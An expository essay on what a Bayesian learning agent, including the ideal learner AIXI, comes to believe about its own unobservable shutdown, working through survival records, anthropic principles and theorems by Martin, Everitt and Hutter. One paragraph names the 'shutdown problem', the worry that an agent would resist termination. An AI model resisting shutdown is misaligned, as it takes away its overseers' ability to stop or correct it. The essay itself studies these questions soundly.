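# What a learning agent should believe about its own shutdown

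## What does it mean that an agent cannot observe its own shutdown?

A learning agent takes in observations, uses them to revise its beliefs, and chooses what to do next. A chess program that improves with play and a rat in a maze are both learning agents. Any such agent can stop for good, as when someone deletes the program or the rat dies. Shutdown is this permanent end of an agent's stream of observations, which many authors simply call death. An agent that is wrong about a maze can find out from later observations, but no observations follow a shutdown, so the agent never finds out if it was wrong about that.

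Two fields bear on what such an agent should believe. The first is universal artificial intelligence, a mathematical theory of idealised learners that can cope with any computable world. Its best-known agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The second is the philosophy of probability, where people have argued since the 1970s about evidence you could only have if you exist.

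### The loop of action and percept

The mathematical work uses a very simple model of an agent, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) sets out its standard form. At each time step, the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and usually a number called the reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The agent is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, and the environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and assigns a probability to each possible next percept.

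Nothing in this loop requires the agent to have a body or want to continue. The loop also places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what the loop leaves out, illustrates this with Alexei, who sees a video game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Alexei never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. The survey's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Every real machine is in Emmy's position. A model that treats the machine like Alexei has trouble representing the possibility that something in the world could destroy it, which is called the anvil problem. But the loop can represent the possibility that the next percept never comes, and a definition of shutdown requires only that.

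### Bayesian updating

An agent seldom knows which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent gives each candidate, or hypothesis, a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes it. The credence before some piece of evidence is the prior and the credence afterwards is the posterior, as Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, explains. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

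posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ (overall probability of the evidence)

Suppose a robot has a button, and each press lights a lamp either green or red. The lamp comes up green nine times in ten under hypothesis A and five times in ten under hypothesis B. The robot starts with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, presses the button, and sees green. Prior times likelihood is 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B, and dividing each by their sum, 0.70, gives posteriors of about 0.64 and 0.36. If the lamp had come up red, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.25, and the robot's credence in A would have dropped to about 0.17.

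Before pressing, the robot could not tell which way its opinion would move. It expected green with probability 0.7 and red with probability 0.3. The average of the two possible posteriors for A, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.5, the same as the prior.

However, evidence cannot separate hypotheses that predict it equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an update as setting the credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then rescaling the rest by a common factor. The ratio between any two remaining possibilities therefore stays the same. When two hypotheses give the same probability to everything the agent will ever see, only the priors can tell them apart, and Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior reasonable. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from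 bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to. In many ordinary inquiries this disagreement matters less as data accumulate, but an agent may never get any data about its own shutdown.

### Shutdown and its lookalikes

Martin and colleagues define death in a line: an agent dies at a given step if, after its action, the environment produces no percept. Because the agent is a rule whose input must end in a percept, a missing percept means no input, hence no further action, and the loop halts. The probability of shutdown at a step is whatever remains after adding up the probabilities of all the percepts that might come:

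hazard = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of every possible next percept)

The probability that an environment model leaves unassigned is called semimeasure loss, and researchers disagree about whether it must be read as a chance of death.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a small example environment they call "perilous". The agent has two actions, and its observation is always blank. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction each time it is used. So after action 2, the only possible percept, a blank observation with a reward of 2, has probability one half, and the remaining half is not assigned to any percept.

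Several familiar events, such as a temporary pause, look like shutdown but are not. If an operator suspends a program on Friday and resumes it on Monday, the next percept arrives days later, but the loop is measured in steps rather than hours, so no step is missing. The program may learn about the pause afterward from a date stamp, but it cannot learn about it during the pause. If nobody ever resumes the program, the pause is a shutdown.

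Warnings, messages asking the agent to stop, and the sight of an engineer walking towards the plug are all percepts. An agent can learn about them as it learns about anything else, including how often no shutdown follows. AI safety researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the worry that an agent with a drive to preserve itself would resist termination. That problem concerns how the agent acts before shutdown, often after a signal it can see. What the agent should believe about a shutdown that comes without a signal is a different problem.

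The end of an episode in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, is the event most likely to be confused with a shutdown the agent cannot observe. A program learning a video game may fall into the same pit ten thousand times. Each fall ends an episode, after which the training process resets the game and adjusts the program so that it falls less often. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such "terminal states" with states from which the agent has no continuation within its own model of the world and no reset from outside. The training process can use the fall as ordinary data because it keeps observing afterward. A robot that learns alone has no such process, so if a fall shuts it down, it can neither learn from the fall nor try again.

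Martin and colleagues also consider a model in which a dead agent receives the same "death-percept" forever. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves identically under both models if this percept carries zero reward, so the choice between the models is partly a matter of convention. An agent in the second model observes that it is dead, but only once its actions no longer make any difference.

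### The observation that never arrives

Now suppose the robot's button has no red lamp. One hypothesis is that pressing the button is safe, and another is that each press has a one-in-ten chance of shutting the robot down. Under both, if the robot is still running after a press, it will perceive a green lamp and a click and receive the same reward. That percept has probability 1 under the safe hypothesis and 0.9 under the risky one. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of shutdown, which produces no percept, so the robot can never use it as evidence.

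In general, let p be the probability that the safe hypothesis gives to some percept, and let q be the hazard under a risky hypothesis that is otherwise identical. The risky hypothesis then gives the same percept a probability of (1 − q) × p, which is never larger than p, so no percept can favour the risky hypothesis over the safe one. With the lamp, possible gains in confidence balanced possible losses. Here the balancing loss would come only from a shutdown, which leaves no agent to record it. An engineer who watches a hundred robots press a hundred buttons doesn't have this problem, because the engineer can count how many shut down.

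Martin and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian agents in general. Only the agent's own death could raise its credence in the risky environment relative to the matching safe one, and the agent cannot learn from its death. They also describe a case in which the agent's experience gives no evidence either way. An agent can take a harmless action or jump off a cliff, and it always takes the harmless action. As long as it does, a world with a deadly cliff and a world with a harmless one produce the same percepts with the same probabilities, so the ratio of its credences in the two worlds stays at its prior value however long it lives.

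This result is limited to hypotheses that differ only in the hazard, and most real dangers have other consequences. A cracked casing, a smell of burning, or the wreck of another robot at the foot of the cliff is a percept that can be more likely if the danger is real. An agent can therefore have evidence that an action is deadly, though not the most direct evidence, since it cannot take the action and observe its own shutdown.

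### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the robot has pressed the button a hundred times and is still running. The hazard is how often pressing the button shuts down a robot of this kind. This is a fact about the world, and the robot's evidence about it is its survival record, the number of hazardous steps it has survived.

The robot needs more than the hazard so far to estimate how likely the next step is to be its last. It also has to consider what it is about to do and whether conditions have changed, for example whether the wiring has worn. In the perilous environment, an agent that has used action 1 a thousand times has run no risk, so its record is no guide to what action 2 would do.

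In Rescorla's account, the standard Bayesian rule for choosing an action is to maximise expected utility. The agent takes the utility of each possible outcome, which measures how much it wants that outcome, and weights it by its credence that the action will lead there. It adds these up for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The choice therefore depends on the agent's utilities as well as its credence about shutdown. A robot that puts the chance of shutdown at one in a hundred might reasonably press the button to put out a fire but refuse to press it for a paperclip. For the same reason, an onlooker cannot infer the robot's credence from its behaviour alone. A robot that never presses the button may think it deadly, or may think it nearly harmless but value its own future very highly.

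*A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), a philosophy thesis partly about reasoning of this kind, gives another reason to keep belief and choice separate. Given some values and decision theories, the theories of belief it compares can lead an agent to act against a policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Carlsmith advises dealing with such conflicts in the theory of decision rather than by changing the credences.

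### Reasoning as a survivor

Only agents that are still running have evidence, so some philosophers doubt that survival can be treated like other data. Neal (2006) remarks in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that a telephone poll misses people who have no telephone. Similarly, an agent that examines its own past will never find one it did not survive. Anthropic reasoning takes this kind of selection into account, and two principles dominate the debate.

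Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if it were a random sample from all the observers in its reference class. If a hypothesis puts N observers in the class, the chance of being any particular one of them is 1/N. SSA therefore favours hypotheses on which observers with the same evidence as the reasoner make up a large share of the class.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer treats its own existence as evidence. The observer raises its credence in each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers the hypothesis contains who might be the one reasoning. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, note the usual complaint that SIA used on its own strongly favors heavily populated universes.

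One of Carlsmith's cases shows how much SSA and SIA can differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a white room if it lands heads, or a million people, each in a white room, if it lands tails. Someone wakes in a white room and knows all this. Under SSA, their credence in heads stays at one half, since everybody wakes in a white room either way. Under SIA, it falls to about one in a million.

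Under SSA, a reasoner treats itself as a sample from a set of observers called the reference class, but SSA does not specify which observers belong to it. The class could include all humans, or all intelligent beings anywhere. Neal objects that the choice of class changes one's conclusions about the world without reflecting any belief about it. Brewer and colleagues reply that the choice makes no substantive difference once the class is large enough for the question. The members can also be observer-moments rather than whole lives, as in Carlsmith, where each member is an observer at a particular time. This matters for shutdown because an agent that runs for a thousand steps adds a thousand observer-moments to its world, while one that shuts down after the third step adds only three.

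## What does Bayes' rule make of a record of survival?

An agent can treat its survival record as ordinary data before choosing between SSA and SIA. Bayes' rule then gives a definite answer, although some philosophers object that survival cannot be evidence if the agent could have observed nothing else. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong applies the rule to the Cold War. Humanity was more likely to survive the Cold War if it was fairly safe, so humanity's survival should raise anyone's credence that the war was fairly safe. Armstrong adds that this doesn't mean it was safe. How far the credence should rise depends on the length of the record and on the prior.

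### A hazard of one in six, or none

Suppose that each press of the robot's button either has a one-in-six chance of shutting the robot down or has no chance of doing so, and that the robot starts with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis. Surviving a press has probability 5/6 if the hazard is real and 1 if it isn't. Each survival therefore multiplies the odds on the hazard by 5/6, and after n survivals

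credence in the hazard = (5/6)ⁿ ÷ (1 + (5/6)ⁿ)

The robot's credence in the hazard falls to 45% after one press, 14% after ten, and 0.4% after thirty. The probability it assigns to the next press shutting it down is one sixth of that credence, so that probability falls from 8.3% at the start to 2.3% after ten presses and 0.07% after thirty.

A robot that starts out more suspicious takes longer to become convinced that it is safe, but not very much longer. If it starts out 99% sure of the hazard, its credence in the hazard drops below one half after 26 survivals. If it starts out giving safety only one chance in a million, this takes 76 survivals.

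The effect of survival on the robot's credence also depends on the size of the suspected hazard. If the suspected hazard is one half per press, ten survivals cut the robot's credence in it from 50% to 0.1%. If it is one in a hundred, they cut it only to 47%, because a robot facing so small a hazard would probably have survived ten presses anyway. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, found the same effect when studying how far engineers can trust safety-critical software that has never failed. A prior on which any faulty program fails almost at once looks pessimistic, but it becomes optimistic after a handful of successes.

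They then looked for the alternative hazard that gives the lowest chance of future survival, and found that it lies between the extremes. For a robot that began evenly split, has survived ten presses, and faces ten more, their formula gives a worst hazard of about 8% per press. The robot's chance of surviving the next ten is then about 83%.

### When the hazard could be anything

A robot with no particular figure in mind might spread its credence evenly over every hazard from 0 to 1, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the hazard is q, the probability of n survivals in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the average of this over all values of q is 1/(n + 1). The average for n + m survivals is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that a robot with n survivals behind it will survive m more presses:

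chance of m more survivals = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After n survivals, the robot's probability of surviving one more press is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The expected hazard is therefore 1/(n + 2). After ten survivals, the robot expects a hazard of one in twelve.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days of recorded history and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, as Zabell recounts in *The Rule of Succession* (1989). People have made fun of this forecast ever since. The same formula gives a stranger result over a longer period, a chance of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, point out that after an unbroken run of n successes, the chance that the next n + 1 trials all succeed is always exactly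 one half. However long the record, the chance of an unbroken future run approaches zero as that run gets longer.

The uniform prior's predictions also depend on what the agent counts as a trial, a problem that Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* tries to fix. A robot with no record gives itself a 1/2 chance of surviving its first day if it applies the rule to days, but only a 1/25 chance if it applies the rule to hours. The gap narrows quickly with experience. After ten days, the two estimates for the next day are 91.7% and 90.9%.

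### The lump on zero

After ten survivals, the robot that began evenly split between a hazard of 1/6 and no hazard is 86% sure that the button is harmless. If the button is harmless, the robot will survive any number of presses, so its credence in surviving forever is also 86%, while a robot with a uniform prior and the same record has a credence of zero.

Zabell traces the difference to the prior. A uniform prior over a continuous range of hazards gives every exact value, including zero, a probability of zero. Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it, so no record of survival can raise that probability. A robot with this prior is therefore certain from the start that the button carries some hazard, even though the prior seems to express ignorance.

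J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy in 1932, which Wagenmakers and colleagues reconstruct. He put half the prior on the hypothesis that the run will never break and spread the other half uniformly over the possible hazards. Since n survivals have probability 1 if the hazard is zero and 1/(n + 1) on average if it isn't, the credence in zero hazard after n survivals is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace's rule gives the same figure for surviving the next press alone, but here it is the robot's credence that it will survive every future press.

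The share of the prior placed on zero hazard can be much smaller than a half. The table gives the chance of further survival for robots that have survived ten presses and differ only in that share, with the rest of the prior spread evenly.

| Further presses | Nothing on zero | 1% on zero | 50% on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 92.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 57.1% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 18.9% | 92.5% |
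| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11.0% | 91.8% |
| Every future press | 0% | 10.0% | 91.7% |

The three robots have had exactly the same experience and nearly agree about the next press, but they disagree widely about the next thousand. A longer record would bring the predictions of the two robots with a lump closer together, since a robot that started with 1% on zero reaches 91% after a thousand survivals. The robot without a lump would still give itself no chance of surviving forever. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) finds the same pattern for software that may be free of faults. The predicted chance of getting through a fixed number of future tasks climbs towards 1 as the clean record grows. If the record stays fixed and the number of future tasks grows, the chance falls towards, but never below, the credence that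 the software has no faults.

So a belief in endless persistence comes from the lump of prior probability, and the survival record only enlarges it. Strictly, the lump must be on hypotheses that leave some chance of never shutting down. If the hazard is constant, the only such hypothesis is a hazard of exactly zero. But if the hazard started at 1/6 and halved with every press, a robot would have about a 70% chance of surviving forever. Martin and colleagues prove a related result for AIXI, whose prior covers every computable environment.

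Whether an agent should have such a lump depends on what the world is like. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Zabell quotes, held that no finite experience could give any probability to a claim about all time to come. Strigini and Povyakalo defend the lump for software because a simple, carefully checked program may contain no faults, in which case it will never fail. But they concede that nobody can be certain a product was faultless, even an old one with a long clean record. Many buttons are harmless, so a robot that rules out in advance that its own button is harmless is too cautious, but that doesn't determine how large the lump should be.

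However large the lump is, the robot has to use the same one to judge whether it is safe and to estimate its hazard. Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, criticise researchers who use one prior to ask whether an effect exists and another to estimate how large it is. A robot with Haldane's prior and ten survivals would make this mistake if it were 11/12 sure of its safety but still reported Laplace's expected hazard of 1/12. That would be its expected hazard if it were sure there was a hazard. Its credence that there is one is only 1/12, so its expected hazard is 1/12 × 1/12, or 1/144.

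### Right about the group, wrong about the unlucky

If 1,000 robots have buttons with the earlier hazard of 1/6 and another 1,000 have harmless ones, about 161 of the first group are still running after ten presses, along with all of the second. Each of these 1,161 survivors has a credence of 14% that its button is dangerous, which matches the share of survivors whose buttons are dangerous. After thirty presses, only about four of the 1,004 survivors have dangerous buttons, which matches the 0.4% given by Bayes' rule.

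The survivors are well calibrated in the sense of Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, which means that when a forecaster gives events a probability of 30%, about 30% of them happen. If the survivors had ignored their records and stayed at 50%, they would have been badly wrong as a group.

The 161 surviving robots with dangerous buttons each began with a credence of 50% in the truth and now have 14%. One common measure of error is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 or 0. By that measure, updating cuts the average error among all survivors from 0.25 to 0.12, but raises it to 0.74 for these 161, even though they followed the rule correctly.

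In most learning, later evidence corrects this kind of bad luck. A robot that sees a run of green lamps by chance will see red ones later. Zabell describes a general result due to Bruno de Finetti, that after enough trials a Bayesian's opinion settles near the frequency observed so far, almost regardless of where it started. But the frequency of shutdown in a robot's own record is always zero. Its next press either adds another survival, which moves its estimate further from the truth, or shuts it down. No later percept will correct the mistake unless there is some other sign of danger, such as a smell of burning.

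These errors become rarer as they become more extreme. Of the thousand robots with dangerous buttons, 161 survive long enough for their credence that the button is dangerous to fall to 14%, and about four survive long enough for it to fall to 0.4%.

### When the prior does not match the cases

The robots' 14% matched the true share, 161 out of 1,161, because half the buttons were dangerous and the robots began with a credence of one half. Suppose instead that 1,800 of the 2,000 buttons are dangerous. About 291 of those robots survive ten presses, along with the 200 whose buttons are harmless, so 59% of the survivors have dangerous buttons. They still report 14%, because their starting credence and their experience are the same as before. If only 200 buttons are dangerous, the share is under 2%, and their 14% is too high.

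Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) state in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* that Bayesian conclusions are reliable over many cases if the prior matches the process that produces the true values in those cases, and can mislead otherwise. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) calls an estimate built on a matching prior "oracular", because the investigator would have to know how future cases will arise.

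Dawid's theorem shows that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, but that expectation rests on the same prior, so the condition remains. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, add that the expectation always holds for someone who learns how every earlier event turned out, but needs a further assumption for someone who doesn't. A surviving robot never learns whether its button was dangerous. It could learn how often such buttons are dangerous from an engineer who keeps count of all 2,000 robots, but not from its own record.

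The mismatch is worst when the prior puts a lump of probability on something that never happens. For example, a million robots might each have a dangerous button and start with a credence of one in a million that it is harmless. After 76 presses, about one robot is still running, and it believes its button is probably harmless. That conclusion would have been fair if one button in a million really had been harmless.

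An agent that doesn't know the true frequencies can choose to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad fix only how much of the prior falls within each of three ranges of the failure rate, then take the least favourable prior that fits. Under a uniform prior, software needs to complete 4,602 tasks without a failure to have a 99% chance of completing the next 46. Their cautious priors give each of the three ranges the same probability as the uniform prior does, but require between about 39,000 and 47,000 tasks, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

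Liu and colleagues prefer a guarantee that holds whatever process produces the cases. The robot could get one such guarantee by ruling out only hazards above about 26%, since those give ten straight survivals a probability below 5%. At most one robot in twenty would then wrongly rule out its true hazard. But that is one in twenty of all the robots that start, including those that shut down along the way. If the true hazard is 30%, about 3% of the robots survive ten presses, and all of those survivors rule out the true hazard.

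## What does the ideal learner AIXI come to believe about its own death?

Unlike the robots in the button examples, which had only a few hypotheses and priors that someone had to choose, AIXI has a hypothesis for every computable environment and one rule that fixes its prior over all of them. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power, so researchers study it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more. If AIXI comes to a false belief about its own shutdown, the cause cannot be a lack of computing power or a failure to consider some computable hypothesis.

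### A prior over every computable world

In the paper that introduced AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter replaced the unknown probabilities of the true environment with a mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of every candidate environment. The mixture extends a method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences of symbols:

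mixture's probability for some percepts = sum over environments of (weight × that environment's probability for those percepts, given the actions)

Each environment starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each percept, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then looks ahead through the possible actions and percepts and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward.

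A uniform prior over hazards gives no probability to complete safety, an instance of what Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, discusses as the "zero prior problem". AIXI's prior over programs avoids this problem because a short program can describe a world in which no button ever does any harm. AIXI therefore gives such worlds some credence from the start, although nobody explicitly built this in.

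How strongly AIXI suspects danger before it has seen anything depends on the programming language, meaning the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

### Programs that stop

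Some of the programs in the mixture stop producing percepts. A program might output one percept, search for a number with some special property, and output the next percept only when it finds one. If no such number exists, it searches forever. Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its search will end. Wyeth and Hutter explain that nobody can therefore filter out the programs that stop producing percepts, so the mixture has to include them.

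A semimeasure is like an ordinary probability distribution, or measure, except that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. The semimeasure loss is 1 minus their sum. The mixture is a semimeasure too, and its loss is the average of the environments' losses, weighted by AIXI's current credence in each. Suppose AIXI has a credence of 80% in a safe environment, 15% in one with a hazard of one in ten, and 5% in a program that will output nothing more. The mixture's loss is then 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.065, or 6.5%.

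Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, examine what it would take to remove the loss in Solomonoff's original mixture. An algorithm can approximate that mixture from below by running all the programs in parallel and adding each program's weight once it has output the given sequence. Removing the programs that eventually stop makes the problem much harder. For some universal machines, no algorithm can even produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value.

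No computable predictor could take the mixture's place, because none can give every computable sequence at least some fixed positive weight. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. After t symbols, the predictor has given the sequence a probability of at most 1 in 2ᵗ, which eventually falls below any fixed positive weight. But the procedure for building the sequence is computable, so the predictor has failed on a computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes how semimeasures get around part of this problem. The mixture of all the semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below can itself be approximated this way, although its step-by-step predictions can't.

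### Reading the loss as a chance of death

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), by the same two researchers, informally treats missing probability as the chance that the environment has ended, but leaves aside whether it is reasonable to think a real environment might end. A year later, Martin and colleagues proposed taking this reading seriously and treating the probability that the mixture loses at each step as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

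The mathematics fits this reading well. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that every semimeasure corresponds to an ordinary probability distribution over sequences that may be finite or infinite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also treats a semimeasure as describing a random string that may end. The missing probability at a step is then the probability that the history ends there. Martin and colleagues add that, whatever the chance of dying at each step, some semimeasure can represent it, and that an agent can reason about death in this way without an explicit concept of it.

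It is less clear that AIXI's loss would track real danger. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it would, and they suggest that one could equally read the loss as ignorance. One reason for doubt is that part of the loss depends only on how easy a step is to describe. A program that copies a safe world up to step 1,000,000 and then stops is only slightly longer than one that copies it forever, but stopping at step 837,412 takes more bits to specify. AIXI therefore gives shutdown more probability at step 1,000,000 than at step 837,412, whatever is happening around it. Hutter notes a related flaw in Solomonoff's mixture, which can predict poorly at steps with short descriptions. AIXI also has no model of the machine it runs on, so nothing connects the end of a program to damage to that machine.

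The theorems below hold however one interprets the semimeasure loss, but they describe AIXI's belief in its own death only if one accepts Martin and colleagues' proposal.

### Safe worlds

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it has no loss after any history, and risky otherwise. They prove (Theorem 9) that if the true environment is computable and safe, AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes.

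The reason is easiest to see when the true environment is deterministic. Suppose it is also safe and has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰. The mixture then gives AIXI's actual history a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰, however long that history becomes. Each time AIXI puts its chance of dying at one half, that probability falls by at least half, so this can happen at most ten times. Smaller estimates also lower the probability, but more slowly. If AIXI runs forever, its estimates must therefore shrink towards zero to keep the probability from falling below 2⁻¹⁰.

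### The safe twin of a risky world

To study risky worlds, Martin and colleagues pair each one with a safe version of itself, using a procedure called Solomonoff normalisation. It divides the probability of each possible next percept by the sum of all of them:

normalised probability = original probability ÷ (1 − loss)

Suppose pressing a button gives a green lamp with probability 0.6 and a red lamp with probability 0.3, and shuts the robot down with probability 0.1. Normalisation raises the probability of green to 2/3 and of red to 1/3. Green is still twice as likely as red, but shutdown is now impossible. We can call the resulting environment the safe twin of the risky one. Every history is at least as probable in the safe twin as in the original, because normalisation always divides by a number no greater than 1.

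One could also normalise the whole mixture, which would give an agent that assigns zero probability to shutdown at every step, even before it had survived any. Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff's normalised mixture predicts just as well as the original. However, the guarantee behind this covers only data from ordinary measures, where the sequence never ends, so it doesn't count ruling out shutdown as an error.

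### Fifty survivals at a hazard of one in ten

Theorem 10 shows that the ratio of AIXI's credence in the true, risky environment to its credence in the safe twin never rises. As with the robot's button, each percept AIXI receives, whatever it is, multiplies this ratio by one minus the hazard of that step.

Suppose that the hazard is 10% at every step and that the risky environment's shortest program is three bits shorter than its twin's. The prior odds are 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, in favour of the risky environment. After the agent survives 50 steps, the odds are 8 × 0.9⁵⁰ to 1, or about 0.04 to 1. The table tracks a thousand agents in the risky environment and, for simplicity, includes only these two hypotheses.

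| Steps survived | Odds on the risky environment | Estimated hazard of the next step | Agents still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 8.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 1 | 7.4% | 349 |
| 20 | 0.97 to 1 | 4.9% | 122 |
| 30 | 0.34 to 1 | 2.5% | 42 |
| 50 | 0.04 to 1 | 0.4% | 5 |

The true hazard is 10% throughout, so an agent that knew the true environment from the start would never change its estimate. AIXI's estimate moves further from that agent's each time it survives a step, and it moves more when the step is more dangerous. Martin and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since AIXI experiences only the histories in which it stays alive. AIXI makes the same mistake as the robot, despite its enormous range of hypotheses.

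The prior odds limit how often the mistake can happen. In the example, the odds become even when 0.9ⁿ, which is also an agent's chance of surviving that long, has fallen to one in eight. In general, if the prior odds on the true risky environment are N to 1, an agent in it has at most a 1 in N chance of surviving until the safe twin looks equally likely. A fixed routine can turn a program that calculates the risky environment's probabilities into one for the safe twin. If that routine added 100 bits, the prior odds would be 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. At a 10% hazard, an agent would have to survive 658 times before the odds became even, and almost no agent would last that long. With a universal machine on which the routine took only three bits, about one agent in eight would. The theorem holds in both cases, but how much it matters depends on an arbitrary choice of machine.

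Theorem 10 also requires the twin to be in the mixture. AIXI meets this condition because the twin of a computable environment is computable too. A designer could build a narrower Bayesian agent whose every hypothesis has a hazard of at least 1% per step, and that agent's estimate could never fall below 1%. The theorem implies a steady decline only in the odds between a risky environment and its own twin, so AIXI's overall estimate need not fall at every step. A smell of burning could shift credence towards other risky environments, and the estimate could jump as step 1,000,000 approached.

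### A limit that no agent may reach

In Theorem 11, Martin and colleagues state that if the true environment is computable and risky, then with probability 1 under that environment, AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero along its actual history as the number of steps goes to infinity. This seems to mean that AIXI is bound to become convinced that it is safe while it is still in danger.

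But an agent with a constant 10% chance of shutting down at each step survives n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so infinite histories have total probability zero. If Theorem 11 covers only agents that survive forever, it holds trivially, because the probability of surviving forever is zero. If it covers all agents, it fails, because an agent that shuts down after 30 steps has only a finite list of estimates, and a finite list has no limit.

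The proof has the same weakness. Martin and colleagues add up, over all steps, the expected squared difference between AIXI's predictions and the safe twin's. They show that the total is finite and conclude that the difference must vanish. But the expectation uses the true environment's probabilities, so it weights each step by the agent's chance of reaching it. With a 10% hazard, the total would be finite even for an agent that never learned anything. If the difference stayed at its maximum of 1 forever, the total would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is only 10.

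Some risky environments give the agent a chance of surviving forever. Wyeth and Hutter give a simple example that ends before its first symbol with probability one half and otherwise never ends. In any such environment, the hazards along almost every endless history have a finite sum, so they must go to zero. AIXI's estimate of the hazard also goes to zero, so it is correct in the limit. Taken literally, then, Theorem 11 does not describe an agent that survives forever in constant danger and wrongly believes itself safe.

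A more useful version applies Theorem 9 to the safe twin. The twin never ends, so AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along almost every history the twin would produce. If the hazard is constant, agents that survive n steps have the same distribution of histories as agents that spend n steps in the twin. So when n is large enough, very few agents reach step n, but nearly all of those that do consider themselves almost safe.

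Theorem 10 is more useful in practice because it involves no limit. It applies after any finite number of steps, whether or not the agent later shuts down, and it gives the exact factor by which surviving each step changes the odds. The five agents left at the bottom of the table are overconfident at step 50, and we can show this without assuming anything about what happens to them later.

### The cliff

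In the earlier example of a cliff from which the agent never jumps, each step AIXI takes has a hazard of zero, so by Theorem 10 surviving it leaves the odds unchanged. If AIXI starts with odds of 8 to 1 that jumping is certain death rather than harmless, the odds are still 8 to 1 after a million steps.

Over the same million steps, AIXI's estimate of the chance that walking will kill it goes towards zero. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI learns "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". The convergence results hold only for the actions that AIXI takes, because its predictions about other actions are never tested. After a fatal jump, the percept probabilities sum to zero and cannot be normalised, so to complete the example, someone has to specify what happens after a jump in the safe twin. It could be a soft landing or anything else, since an agent that only walks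 will never observe it.

Now suppose that a jump kills only half the time, and that a bolder agent with the same prior odds of 8 to 1 survives ten jumps. Each survival halves its odds, leaving them at 1 to 128. Only about one agent in a thousand would survive ten such jumps, but that agent would be almost certain that jumping is harmless. The agent that only walked would still have odds of 8 to 1, which are much closer to the truth.

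The cautious agent is more accurate only because its prior happened to favour the truth. If the drop is actually a small step down, an agent that starts out believing it is deadly may never learn otherwise. Leike and Hutter observe that AIXI in general explores too little to remove the bias in its prior.

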